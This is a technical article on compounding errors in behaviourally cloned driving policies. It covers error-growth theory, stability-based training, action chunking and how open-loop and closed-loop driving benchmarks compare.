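# Compounding errors in cloned driving policies, and whether predicting future images reduces them

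## Behavioural cloning of driving, and how a cloned driver is tested

Behavioural cloning teaches a computer to drive by example. A recorder stores camera images and the driver's steering and pedal inputs while a human drives, and a neural network then learns to produce the same controls from the same images. ALVINN steered a test vehicle this way in 1989, NVIDIA revived the idea with a deeper network in 2016, and most systems that drive from camera images still rely on it. A well-known weakness is that a cloned driver's small errors carry the car to places where the human never took it, so the network has no examples to go by there. Researchers have tried several remedies, including training the network to predict future camera images as well as the driving controls. They use test scores to judge whether a remedy works, but the tests differ more than one would expect from their names.

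### What the network learns to copy

The trained network is the *policy*, and the driver it copies is the *expert*, which may be a person or a program. The *state* is the car's actual position, heading and speed at one moment, together with the scene around it. The policy receives an *observation* rather than the state itself. The observation consists of camera frames and any other inputs the engineers supply, such as speed, a route or laser-scanner returns. The policy outputs an *action*, which is either a direct command to the wheel and pedals or a short path for the next few seconds.

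Training then minimises one number, the cloning loss:

loss(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( π_θ(o_t), a_t )

Here o_t is a recorded observation, a_t is the expert's action at that moment, π_θ is the policy with adjustable weights θ, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the policy's action and the expert's, for example as a squared difference. The sum runs over the N recorded pairs.

All of those pairs come from the expert's own drives, so the average loss covers only states the expert visited. A policy can reach a tiny loss and still behave badly half a metre to the left of the expert's line, because the loss does not measure its behaviour there. Le Mero, Yi and colleagues, in *A Survey on Imitation Learning Techniques for End-to-End Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute this problem to an assumption that cloning takes from ordinary supervised learning, that the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs.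 The assumption holds for a program that labels photographs but fails for one that steers, because steering changes the next input.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, May 2026) describes a small project that shows the whole procedure. Kieto cloned the built-in autopilot of CARLA, an open-source simulator with computer-drawn towns. The training data came from 448 recordings, typically 30 seconds long, made at a target speed of 18 mph on roads with no traffic. Cutting the recordings into overlapping five-frame windows gave 236,882 examples, or about 3.3 hours of driving. The network has 1.36 million parameters and outputs throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second.

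On parts of the recordings that Kieto held back from training, the network's steering differed from the autopilot's by an average of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. This error is small partly because 89% of the windows show straight driving. The average steering command in the data is only 0.030 in size, so a network that never turned the wheel would have been off by about 0.030.

Alone on the road, the policy followed lanes and took turns for hours without a collision, on both training routes and new ones. Kieto also saw it leave the road and steer back, although no recording began more than 0.25 m or 3° off course. These are Kieto's observations, with no log of routes completed or mistakes made. The policy also received a list of lane-centre points, computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, that a real car would not have, and route markers were visible in the camera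 images. Kieto acknowledges all of this and calls the close offline fit "only a precondition" for driving.

### From one camera frame to the next

Larger systems mostly plan a path and leave the steering to a separate controller. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in enough detail to follow a single frame through it. They built it by adapting openpilot, a driver-assistance model already in use on public roads, to follow a route in a simulator.

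The policy takes in the newest pair of camera frames and seven earlier pairs, spaced 0.2 seconds apart. A vision network with 353 million parameters turns each pair into 32 vectors of 512 numbers. A much smaller network combines these with the car's speed and route, and outputs eight waypoints, each a position and heading, that cover the next four seconds. Hand-written rules keep the shape of this path but reset the speed along it to the lowest of three values: the speed set from the plan, the speed the coming curve allows, and the speed the vehicle in front allows. The controller then calculates the wheel angle and braking needed to follow the path at that speed. The simulator moves the car and renders the next image from its new position. This cycle repeats every tenth of a second, so a new plan replaces the old one long before the car has finished driving it.

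The controller that carries out the network's plan can cause crashes that look like the network's fault. When Gao and colleagues passed the raw plan straight to the controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. The controller tracks positions and has no penalty on steering, so when a plan required harder braking than the brakes could give, it steered instead.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded observations and compares its output with the recorded driving. The output, however bad it is, doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the recording. Kieto's 0.013 is an open-loop result. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and so determine what the camera sees next. Kieto's hours of driving come from a closed-loop test. Open-loop tests need few resources and use real images, but they miss an effect that NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E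 Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) describes, that "a small planning error can change future observations, interactions, and risk".

The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human took. It is unreliable. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset, involve trivial straight driving. A small network that only extrapolated the car's past motion, with no camera input, achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes. The measure also penalizes safe paths that differ from the human's.

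### What the benchmarks let the car do

**NAVSIM v1** was a response to those faults. It queries the policy once, on a real recorded frame, and holds the resulting four-second plan fixed. A controller and a simple model of the car's motion carry out the plan in a bird's-eye view of the scene while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no second image, so this is still an open-loop test, but the score now depends on what would have happened to the car. That score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

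PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and to 0.5 if it causes one with a static object. DAC falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. A 0 on either makes the score for the whole scene 0. EP measures progress along the route, TTC checks the time-to-collision margin to other vehicles, and C measures comfort. Papers usually multiply the score by 100 and average it over about 12,000 test scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating the overall score from averaged subscores, since an average of products is not the product of the averages.

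On this scale, the human drivers score about 95 and a car that holds its speed and heading constant scores 22. The car scores so low because the benchmark's makers deliberately removed the scenes that such a car handles well. On the unfiltered data, it scores 79 and the humans score 91.

**NAVSIM v2** adds a second stage to the test. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, reconstructed each scene in 3D and rendered new camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached four seconds later, up to 2 m to either side. The policy plans once from the real frame and once from each of these views. The second stage's score gives the most weight to the views nearest the end of the first plan, and the benchmark multiplies it by the first stage's score. Other vehicles now react to the car. The extended score, EPDMS, adds checks on driving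 direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans, and does not penalise violations that the human driver also committed.

The second stage brings the test modestly closer to a full closed-loop simulator. Cao and colleagues compared scores for 83 planners with the simulator's results, and their two-stage test explained 80% of the variation, against 70% for the best single-stage test. Those planners received exact positions and maps instead of camera images, so the figure may not carry over to policies that drive from pixels. EPDMS scores are also easy to misread, because many papers compute them on the v1 test set, navtest, which has no second stage. Scores there are around 90, while a leading system gets 57 on navhard, the two-stage set.

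**Bench2Drive** tests policies entirely in closed loop. The policy drives 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around a hazard such as a vehicle cutting in. The Driving Score takes the share of each route the car completes, multiplies it by a penalty factor for every infraction, and averages over routes. With a penalty factor of 0.6, a car that finished 80% of a route and had one collision would score 48 out of 100 on that route. The Success Rate is stricter, counting only routes that the car finishes in time with no infractions. The top Driving Score on the public leaderboard is 89.07. The benchmark's weakness is that its images are computer graphics, so a policy that drives well in the simulator may not drive well on a real street.

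**HUGSIM** is also closed-loop, but it renders its images from 3D reconstructions of recorded streets, updating the view as the car moves. The public set has 436 scenarios in four levels of difficulty; the easiest adds no vehicles, and the hardest adds cars that try to intercept the policy's path. *HUGSIM* (2024) defines the HD-Score as NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C) / 7, calculated at each moment, averaged over the drive, and multiplied by the share of the route completed. Without that last factor, a parked car would score very well. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses a set of 345 scenarios and *DriveWLA* (2026) uses a corrected version of the scoring program.

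**AlpaSim**, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, also renders reconstructed real scenes and lets the policy act ten times a second. In the main track of its 2026 challenge, the other road users replay their recorded movements, so they don't try to avoid the policy's car. According to Gao and colleagues, a single drive scores zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 m or more from the route corridor. Otherwise the score rises with progress and reaches 1 once the car has covered 80% of the recorded distance. The official leaderboard converts results into a separate "policy capability" rating. On October 22, 2026, NVIDIA fixed an error that had been recording false corridor failures, and it re-scored every entry, so rankings copied before that date may be wrong.

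Gao and colleagues ran the same models on three of these benchmarks, which makes it possible to see how far an open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving:

| Model | NAVSIM v1 (PDMS, 0–100) | AlpaSim (0–1) | HUGSIM (HD-Score, 0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |
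| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 |

DrivoR has the best open-loop score but scores zero in half of the AlpaSim scenes. Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained inside AlpaSim, while the other models had not been trained on its rendered images, and Gao and colleagues tuned their own system on the test scenes. WA-JEPA matches Lao Siji on HUGSIM, which Lao Siji was not trained on. Much of the AlpaSim gap is therefore probably due to practice with the simulator. Still, DrivoR leads Lao Siji by five points in open loop and trails it clearly in both closed-loop tests, so a PDMS above 90 is weak evidence that a policy can drive.

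### How much of current driving is still cloning

*DriveZero*, a September 2026 technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, states that most existing driving systems learn by imitating human driving logs. NVIDIA likewise says the newer driving models that reason in language are mostly trained in open loop.

Developers now often follow cloning with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. Its effect on drift depends on where the policy tries those actions. AutoVLA takes its reward from a score for planned paths on recorded scenes, so the policy never sees anything outside the recording during training. NVIDIA's AlpaGym instead runs the policy in the AlpaSim simulator, where every braking and steering choice affects what follows, as NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*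 explains. Training in a simulator exposes the policy to its own mistakes, but it takes far more computing because the simulator has to render new camera images at every step.

DriveZero avoids rendering images during reinforcement learning by training two models in sequence. The first, a "teacher" with 5.7 million parameters, takes exact positions and maps as input and is trained purely by reinforcement learning, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. The second, a camera-only "student", then learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. The student scored 95.3 PDMS, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. It also scored 57.1 EPDMS on navhard and had an HD-Score of 46.6 out of 100 on HUGSIM.

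The comparison with humans is less striking than it sounds, because part of the student learned to rank its candidate paths using scoring rules from the same family as PDMS. Though no human path served as a target, the student's training was still a form of cloning, since it learned to match an expert's output, mostly on frames from recorded drives. The expert had improved a great deal, but the student's own steering still did not affect which states it trained on.

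## How a small steering error grows

A cloned driver learns from states that another driver reached, but then has to drive through states that its own steering produces. This can lead to covariate shift and compounding error, which usually occur together, though either can occur alone. Writers often don't distinguish between them. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) refers to "compounding error caused by covariate shift". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses "covariate shift" for the whole process by which a policy departs from the expert's path.

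*Covariate shift* is a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it drives. A policy trained on dry roads has this problem from the first frame of a drive in the rain, before it has moved the wheel. Its steering error may be larger in the rain, perhaps twice as large, but if the error is no larger in the tenth minute than in the first, it has not compounded.

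*Compounding error* means that a mistake now makes later mistakes in the same drive larger or more likely. This can happen even when the training states match the states the car reaches under the policy, including positions at the edge of the lane. Suppose the nearer lane marking drops out of the camera's view at the edge, so that the policy steers wrongly in one frame in 50 there, compared with one in 1,000 at the centre. A mistake at the centre can carry the car to the edge, where mistakes are 20 times as common. More training examples from the edge wouldn't help much, because the image lacks the information needed to steer correctly.

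### A steering bias of 0.2°

Take a car with 2.7 m between its axles, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. Its policy steers perfectly except that it always holds the front wheels 0.2° too far to the left. Engineers often simplify a car to a bicycle, with one wheel per axle and no tyre slip. The car then turns at the rate

turn rate = v · tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. For these numbers the rate is about 1.5° per second. The heading error grows in proportion to time, and the sideways speed grows with the heading error, so the distance from the line grows with the square of time:

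offset = v² · δ · t² / (2L)

with δ in radians (0.2° is 0.0035 rad). The car is 0.26 m off its line after one second and 1.03 m off after two. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side of a 3.5 m lane, so this one crosses the marking after about 1.8 seconds.

An error of 0.2° is not large by the standards of published systems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report a mean steering error of 1.26° on one public dataset and 0.17° on their own recordings from around San Jose in *End-to-end Multi-Modal Multi-Task Vehicle Control*. Those figures average the error's size and ignore its direction, but errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel on the road, unlike a consistent bias to one side. The figures may also refer to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the road wheels. Even so, errors accumulated when Yang and colleagues put their network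 in a real car, and they had to add synthetic failure cases to its training data.

A policy that sees the road doesn't hold a fixed angle, of course. It can notice that the car is off its line and steer back. The simplest description of such a policy is

steering = bias − k1 · offset − k2 · heading error

where k1 and k2, the *gains*, set how strongly the policy reacts to each kind of deviation. Putting this into the bicycle model gives

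offset″ + (v·k2/L) · offset′ + (v²·k1/L) · offset = (v²/L) · bias

in which each prime mark stands for a rate of change over time. A weight on a spring obeys the same equation: k1 acts as the spring, k2 as the damper, and the bias as a constant push. If both gains are positive, the motion dies down and the car settles where spring and push balance, at an offset of bias/k1. For k1 = 0.01 rad/m that is 0.35 m. The bias hasn't gone away, but it now costs the car a third of a metre instead of its lane.

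The gains decide nearly everything, as these four policies with the same 0.2° bias show:

| Policy reacts to | k1 (rad/m) | k2 | Offset after 2 s | After 4 s | After 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.03 m | 4.1 m | 9.3 m |
| heading only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 m | 0.76 m | 1.2 m |
| heading and offset | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.24 m | 0.33 m | 0.35 m |
| heading, and offset with the wrong sign | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.47 m | 1.9 m | 5.7 m |

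Suppose the expert uses the gains in the third row, with no bias. The policy in that row then has covariate shift without compounding error. It stays 0.35 m from the expert's path for the whole drive, but its steering differs from the expert's by the same 0.2° after an hour as at the start. The policy in the first row reaches a position after two seconds where the expert would steer 1.6° to the right, so its error has grown from 0.2° to about 1.8° although its output never changed. In the last row, the offset itself adds to the error, and after the initial transient the car's deviation roughly doubles every 1.4 seconds. At two seconds, that policy's deviation is still only 13 cm larger than that of the policy that reacts to heading alone, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

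Cloning has particular trouble estimating k1. On a recorded drive where the expert stays within about 10 cm of the line, changing k1 from 0.01 to −0.01 alters the predicted steering by at most 0.002 rad, or 0.11°. This change determines whether the car holds its lane or leaves the road, but its effect on predictions for the training data is smaller than the average error Yang and colleagues achieved. The more closely the expert follows the line, the less information the data contain about how to return to it. If the expert never left the line, every value of k1 would fit the recordings equally well.

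More data of the same kind helps a little. If human steering scatters by about 1° around the rule, and the car's position by about 10 cm, some 5,000 independent frames would be enough to estimate k1 to within 0.0025. But consecutive video frames are far from independent, and a neural network in effect has a different k1 for each kind of road, light and bend. Some recordings even push the estimate towards the wrong sign. During a lane change to the left, for example, a car that is already left of its old lane's centre is still heading further left.

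### The quadratic bound

The steering example follows one car with a known fault. For cloned policies in general, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the performance gap between a policy and its expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

The setting has T time steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, with 0 for driving properly and 1 for the worst that can happen in a step. On states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. The argument takes four steps:

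1. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, the two have taken the same actions, so the policy is still in states that the expert would visit.
2. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε, the error rate on the expert's own states.
3. After that disagreement nothing is known about the policy's behaviour. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every step left, which makes T − t + 1.
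4. Adding these up over all t gives at most ε · (T + (T−1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T+1)/2, which is never more than εT².

Only the third step makes the growth quadratic. A longer drive has more moments when the first mistake can happen and more time for that mistake to affect the driving.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 600, a minute of driving at ten decisions a second, a policy that undoes each mistake at once has an expected εT = 0.6 bad steps. For a policy that never undoes a mistake, the expected number is the sum over all steps of the probability that a mistake has already happened, 1 − 0.999^t, which is about 149. The two policies would have the same score in an open-loop test. The second policy has a 45% chance of making a mistake during the minute, and when it does, more than half the steps in the drive are bad on average. Doubling the drive to two minutes doubles the first policy's expected number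 of bad steps to 1.2 and raises the second's to about 502.

The quadratic bound is pessimistic for lane keeping, because a car that drifts a little can usually recover, as Kieto's did. If recovery takes 20 steps, or two seconds, the expected number of bad steps in the minute is around 12, and it grows in proportion to T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) later proved a guarantee of linear growth for policies trained on labelled states from their own drives. The quadratic bound is more accurate for choices that the car can't undo, such as driving past the exit.

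The bound can also understate the risk. The error rate ε is measured on the expert's roads, and a new town or snowfall raises it before any compounding begins. The cost also counts steps rather than damage, so a step spent against a guardrail counts the same as one spent in the wrong lane. The most serious problem, though, is defining a mistake when the action is a steering angle.

Errors do not always grow quadratically. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) sorts imitation problems into three regimes by difficulty. In the easiest, plain cloning does well. In the hardest, the policy reaches states for which the expert's data offer no guidance. In the middle "Goldilocks" regime, cloning fails but the problem is still solvable. This middle regime is defined by a limit on the *density ratio*, which measures how much more often the policy visits a state than the expert did. If no state is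 more than C times as common for the policy as for the expert, the policy's error rate on its own drive is at most C·ε. With C = 10, the minute of driving above would contain at most 6 mistakes on average instead of 0.6. This limit on the error rate is higher, but it does not increase with the length of the drive.

Whether driving meets this condition depends on the data. If the data records only one careful driver, the ratio has no limit, because the policy can reach positions the driver never did. A fleet's recordings contain almost every position on the road, but many of those positions come from lane changes and overtaking, when the driver was not trying to return to the lane. The corrections in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* also require "one-step recoverability", which the paper calls "often a very strong requirement". A car at 20 m/s that is a metre off line and pointing 3° away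 cannot get back on course within a tenth of a second. With the gains in the third row of the table, it would need several seconds.

### When the action is an angle

Ross and Bagnell's ε is the probability of choosing a different action from the expert. It can be small for a program that chooses between left, right and straight on. But a network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so by this definition it errs at nearly every step. When ε is close to 1, the bound is larger than T, the maximum possible total cost of the drive, so it is uninformative.

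Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a small example. A learner sees n exact samples of an unknown curve whose slope never exceeds 1. It can learn the curve to an average error of about 1/n, but the probability that its guess at a new point is exactly right is still zero. Replacing ε in the quadratic bound with the average size of the steering error is not valid in general, and the true growth can be exponential.

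Their main theorem concerns systems that look harmless. They require *exponential stability*, which means that the effects of any disturbance fade at a fixed rate. If two copies of the system start apart or receive different actions, then

gap after t steps ≤ C·ρ^t · (initial gap) + Σ C·ρ^(t−j) · (difference in actions at step j)

with ρ below 1. This must hold both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and has no randomness, and the learner sees only the expert's recordings, with no knowledge of how the system responds to actions. The learned policy must be "simple", meaning that it changes smoothly with the state, depends only on the present state, and adds at most a random noise that is the same everywhere. Under these conditions some systems exist in which every such policy has an error on execution of at least

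constant · min(1.05^T · ε, a fixed ceiling)

where ε is now the size of the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states. Ignoring the constants, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 142 steps, or 14 seconds at ten steps a second. The result holds for any training method that uses only the recordings.

The proof resembles the problem with k1. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore destabilises at least one of the systems.

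In an experiment on a system of this kind, an ordinary cloned network compounded its errors badly. A diffusion policy did better. It generates actions by removing noise from a random start, so its randomness can differ from state to state. Executing its actions in blocks of four or eight improved it further. Sending no control input, or pure noise, gave larger errors at first but smaller errors than every learned policy in the end, because the system settles by itself. The system was built to be hard, so the result shows that the danger exists but gives little evidence of how often real machines run into it.

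Driving only partly fits the theorem's conditions. A car's position in its lane isn't stable by itself. If the wheel turns briefly and then straightens, the car keeps its new heading and moves steadily further from the line. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when a learner must allow for unstable systems, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. But an uncorrected car drifts in proportion to time or its square, as the first two rows of the table show, and the drift becomes exponential only when a policy applies the wrong feedback.

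The other condition, that the learner doesn't know how the system responds, holds only partly for driving. A learner that knew this could consider only policies that keep the system steady and so avoid the problem, although the search might take enormous computation. Engineers know how a car responds to its steering wheel and that k1 ought to be positive. They know much less about how the camera image changes with the car's position, or how other drivers will react.

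Two of the positive results in the same work are more encouraging for driving. If the learned policy and the car together are exponentially stable, the execution error is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the drive:

execution error ≤ C·(2 + S)/(1 − ρ) · (error on the expert's states)

where S limits how sharply the policy's output changes with the state. With C = 1, S = 1 and ρ = 0.9 the multiple is 30. The third row of the steering table has the same character, since its offset stops at bias/k1. The second result is that ordinary cloning suffices if the expert stabilises the system and its recordings are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Human drivers meet the first half of that condition easily. They fail the second because they drive well.

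A 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra seems at first to contradict this. As Simchowitz and colleagues describe it, a longer task may do no harm if training uses the log-loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Longer drives supply more training data, so if N recorded drives of T steps each all help to train one policy, the error rate per step, ε, may fall as fast as 1/(N·T). Then εT² is proportional to T/N, which is the same fraction of the drive whatever its length.

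However, the analysis measures success by the probability of matching the expert's choices, a standard that a steering angle can't meet. The standard suits discrete decisions, such as which lane to take or whether to go at an amber light, provided the policy can represent what the expert does. That condition can fail even for a lane change, because a human driver who checks a mirror first uses information that a policy with only a front camera doesn't have.

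Rounding the steering angle to a fixed list of values would turn it into a choice, as in many recent models that treat actions like words in a sentence. Rounding adds its own small error, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can also compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, find that the effect of rounding grows only as a power of T if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. Some ways of rounding violate the smoothness condition. Cao and Xie propose adding a learned model of the system to remove the need for it, though they still assume the system is stable.

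Stability may also depend partly on the controller that carries out the network's plan. Robot arms often have a controller that pulls the arm towards a target position and resists rapid motion. Its stiffness sets the strength of the pull, and its damping sets the strength of the resistance. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses cloning for such machines. In its basic case, random errors in the targets produce larger position errors when the controller is stiffer, because the controller multiplies each error by its stiffness, and smaller ones when it has more damping. Policies with the same validation loss can therefore fail at different rates under different controllers. The analysis assumes that errors at successive steps are independent, and a constant steering bias violates that assumption. Still, the controller matters in cars too, since Lao Siji's controller caused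 spins.

### Training for stability

If stable feedback prevents drift, training could reward it directly. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a second term to the cloning loss. The method needs no new recordings.

They compare the robot's current state with a nearby state from the data and ask whether the difference between them will shrink. The difference has two parts, one in the robot's own state and one in its surroundings. Close to the recorded state, a matrix A gives the rate of change of both:

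rate of change of difference = A · difference

The matrix combines the physics with the policy's sensitivity, that is, how much its action would change if the state changed slightly. Small differences die out if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. (An eigenvalue is the rate at which a particular combination of differences grows or shrinks.) The new loss is

cloning loss + λ · Σ max(0, real part of each eigenvalue)

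with λ setting the weight of the second term. During training, the network's weights move towards matching the expert and away from any response that would push the robot further off.

In the steering example, A is a two-by-two matrix. The policy that holds its lane has eigenvalues of about −1.1 and −1.3 per second, so its penalty is zero. The policy with the wrong sign has eigenvalues of +0.5 and −2.9, and the positive one adds 0.5λ to its loss at every training state. The new term therefore penalises the wrong sign even at the centre of the lane, where the fault barely affects the cloning loss.

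However, the penalty misses some cars that drift off line. If a car doesn't react to its offset, one eigenvalue is exactly zero, and if it has no feedback at all, both are. The penalty is zero in each case, although after six seconds one car is more than a metre off line and the other more than nine metres. To catch these cases, the formula would have to penalise any eigenvalue that isn't some distance below zero.

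The calculation also requires a model of how the surroundings respond to the robot. Without one, Mehta and colleagues penalise only the part of A that describes the robot itself, and try to make the robot less sensitive to changes in its surroundings. They then bound how far the robot can stray when its surroundings differ from training by at most a fixed amount. The bound grows exponentially with time unless that sensitivity is zero, so it guarantees little over a long drive, even if the robot's actual deviation stays small.

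Reducing the sensitivity is also risky for a car because it has to react to the cars ahead. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict, in which a robot can satisfy the stability condition by stopping and never finishing its task. They keep the ordinary cloning loss to prevent this, so the balance between stability and imitation depends on the choice of λ.

The Stable-BC paper reports that its method was more robust than the alternatives tested in several simulations, one of them with visual input, and on a robot arm that people taught to play simplified air hockey. For a camera-driven car, the main obstacle is measuring how sensitive the steering is to the car's position. The network receives images, not the car's offset, so engineers need some way to find out how the image, and then the steering, would change if the car moved ten centimetres to the left. Stable-BC's guarantee also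 covers only small deviations from recorded states, so it doesn't apply to a car that has already crossed into the next lane.

### Committing to several actions

The other remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a block of k actions from one observation and the robot executes some or all of them before the next observation is used. Nearly every large robot-learning project now uses it, and a common explanation is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to compound an error.

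The quadratic bound shows that this explanation depends on how often a block contains a mistake. Predicting actions in blocks of ten cuts the minute of driving from 600 decisions to 60. If each decision is still wrong with probability 0.001 and the car never undoes a mistake, the expected number of bad steps falls from 149 to about 18. But predicting ten actions is harder than predicting one. If a block is ten times as likely to contain a mistake that throws the car off course, the expected number is about 152, which is no better than predicting one action at a time.

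In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the common explanation that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions. They used a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. In theory it gains as much as chunking does. For smooth systems without randomness, they show that a policy acting on the current state can multiply its error by up to 2^T over T steps. With blocks of k actions, or a delay of k steps, the factor is about (k+1)^(T/k), provided the policy accurately predicts the expert's later actions from the older observation. Over 20 steps, the factor is roughly a million for the ordinary policy, 1,296 for k = 5 and 121 for k = 10.

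An older observation is more likely to resemble the training data because the policy has had less time to drift off course by then. Relying on older observations makes the policy react more slowly, but it also reacts less to the results of its own mistakes.

The experiments used diffusion policies on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, Libero and Robomimic. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded in some of them:

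| Tasks | One action from the current observation | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking, so chunking's gain there can't come from making fewer decisions. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only half of chunking's gain. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to the varying delays within a block, where the first action is based on a fresh observation and the last on an old one. A chunked policy therefore behaves like a group of slightly different predictors whose errors partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random at each step restores most of the missing performance.

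Some of the benefit of executing several actions in a row has nothing to do with compounding. Human demonstrators pause, for instance to check their grip before pulling a drawer, and a policy that sees only the present image can't tell how long the pause has lasted. On Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current observation did. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise finds that compounding errors matter but do not alone explain why robots do better when they execute several actions in a row. It mattered more whether the expert's actions depended only on the present state. Compounding played a significant role only with the smallest training set, which had 100 demonstrations. Beyond 200 demonstrations, more data changed the preferred number of consecutive actions only modestly.

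None of these tests involved a car. Human drivers also respond to what they saw a moment ago, so a short delay might well improve the fit to their steering. It would barely affect lane position, since half a second with the 0.2° bias and no correction moves the car only 6 cm off its line. In that half second, however, the car covers 10 m, and if the vehicle ahead brakes hard at 6 m/s², the gap closes by 0.75 m before the policy responds, a kind of risk that a robot arm on a table rarely faces.

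Driving policies that plan several seconds ahead, such as Lao Siji, usually do not use chunking in practice, because they replace each plan after a fraction of a second. If the car kept one plan for longer, its controller would steer it back to that path after a disturbance. But each new plan starts from the car's current position, so the controller has no record of the path the car has left, and the correction again depends on the network.

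## Telling drift from other failures of a cloned driver

When a cloned policy drives off the road at a junction, it may have drifted there through small errors that it didn't correct. It may also have failed to follow the instruction to turn, repeated its previous action, or lacked information that its expert had. These failures need different remedies, so teaching a policy to return to its lane won't help if it never pulls away when the light turns green.

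Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, released in November, separate some of these causes for one ordinary manoeuvre, the right-angle turn.

### Good plans and failed turns

The benchmark has 269 left and right turns at ordinary junctions, all of which the human driver made in the original recording. Of these, 99 come from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim, and 113 from Odyssey, a newer closed-loop benchmark of 100 city routes, also rendered from real drives. Each turn is scored from 20 m before the junction to 5 m past it. The car fails if it leaves the drivable area, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure. On HUGSIM, every model drives each turn from eight slightly different starts, for example half a metre to one side or pointing 3° off.

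Gao and colleagues tested six released models and a policy of their own, which, like Lao Siji, is an adapted openpilot. These are the percentages of turns passed:

| Policy | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| py123d_garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| The team's own | 76 | 56 | 47 |
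| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The four released models with a NAVSIM score turned far more reliably on NAVSIM than in closed loop. The team tested them on the 2,406 NAVSIM test frames from which the human turned at least 30° within four seconds. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far in the same direction and passed the checks for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The models succeeded on 86–95% of these frames but passed only 9–68% of the turns in closed loop, even under a more lenient rule. WA-JEPA had both the lowest and the highest closed-loop rates, so the simulator also matters a great deal. Models did best on the benchmark their developers had used, passing 64% of turns there on average and 36% on the other two.

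The contrast does not prove drift, because the NAVSIM task is also easier. In about half of its frames the car is already turning, so the plan only has to continue the motion.

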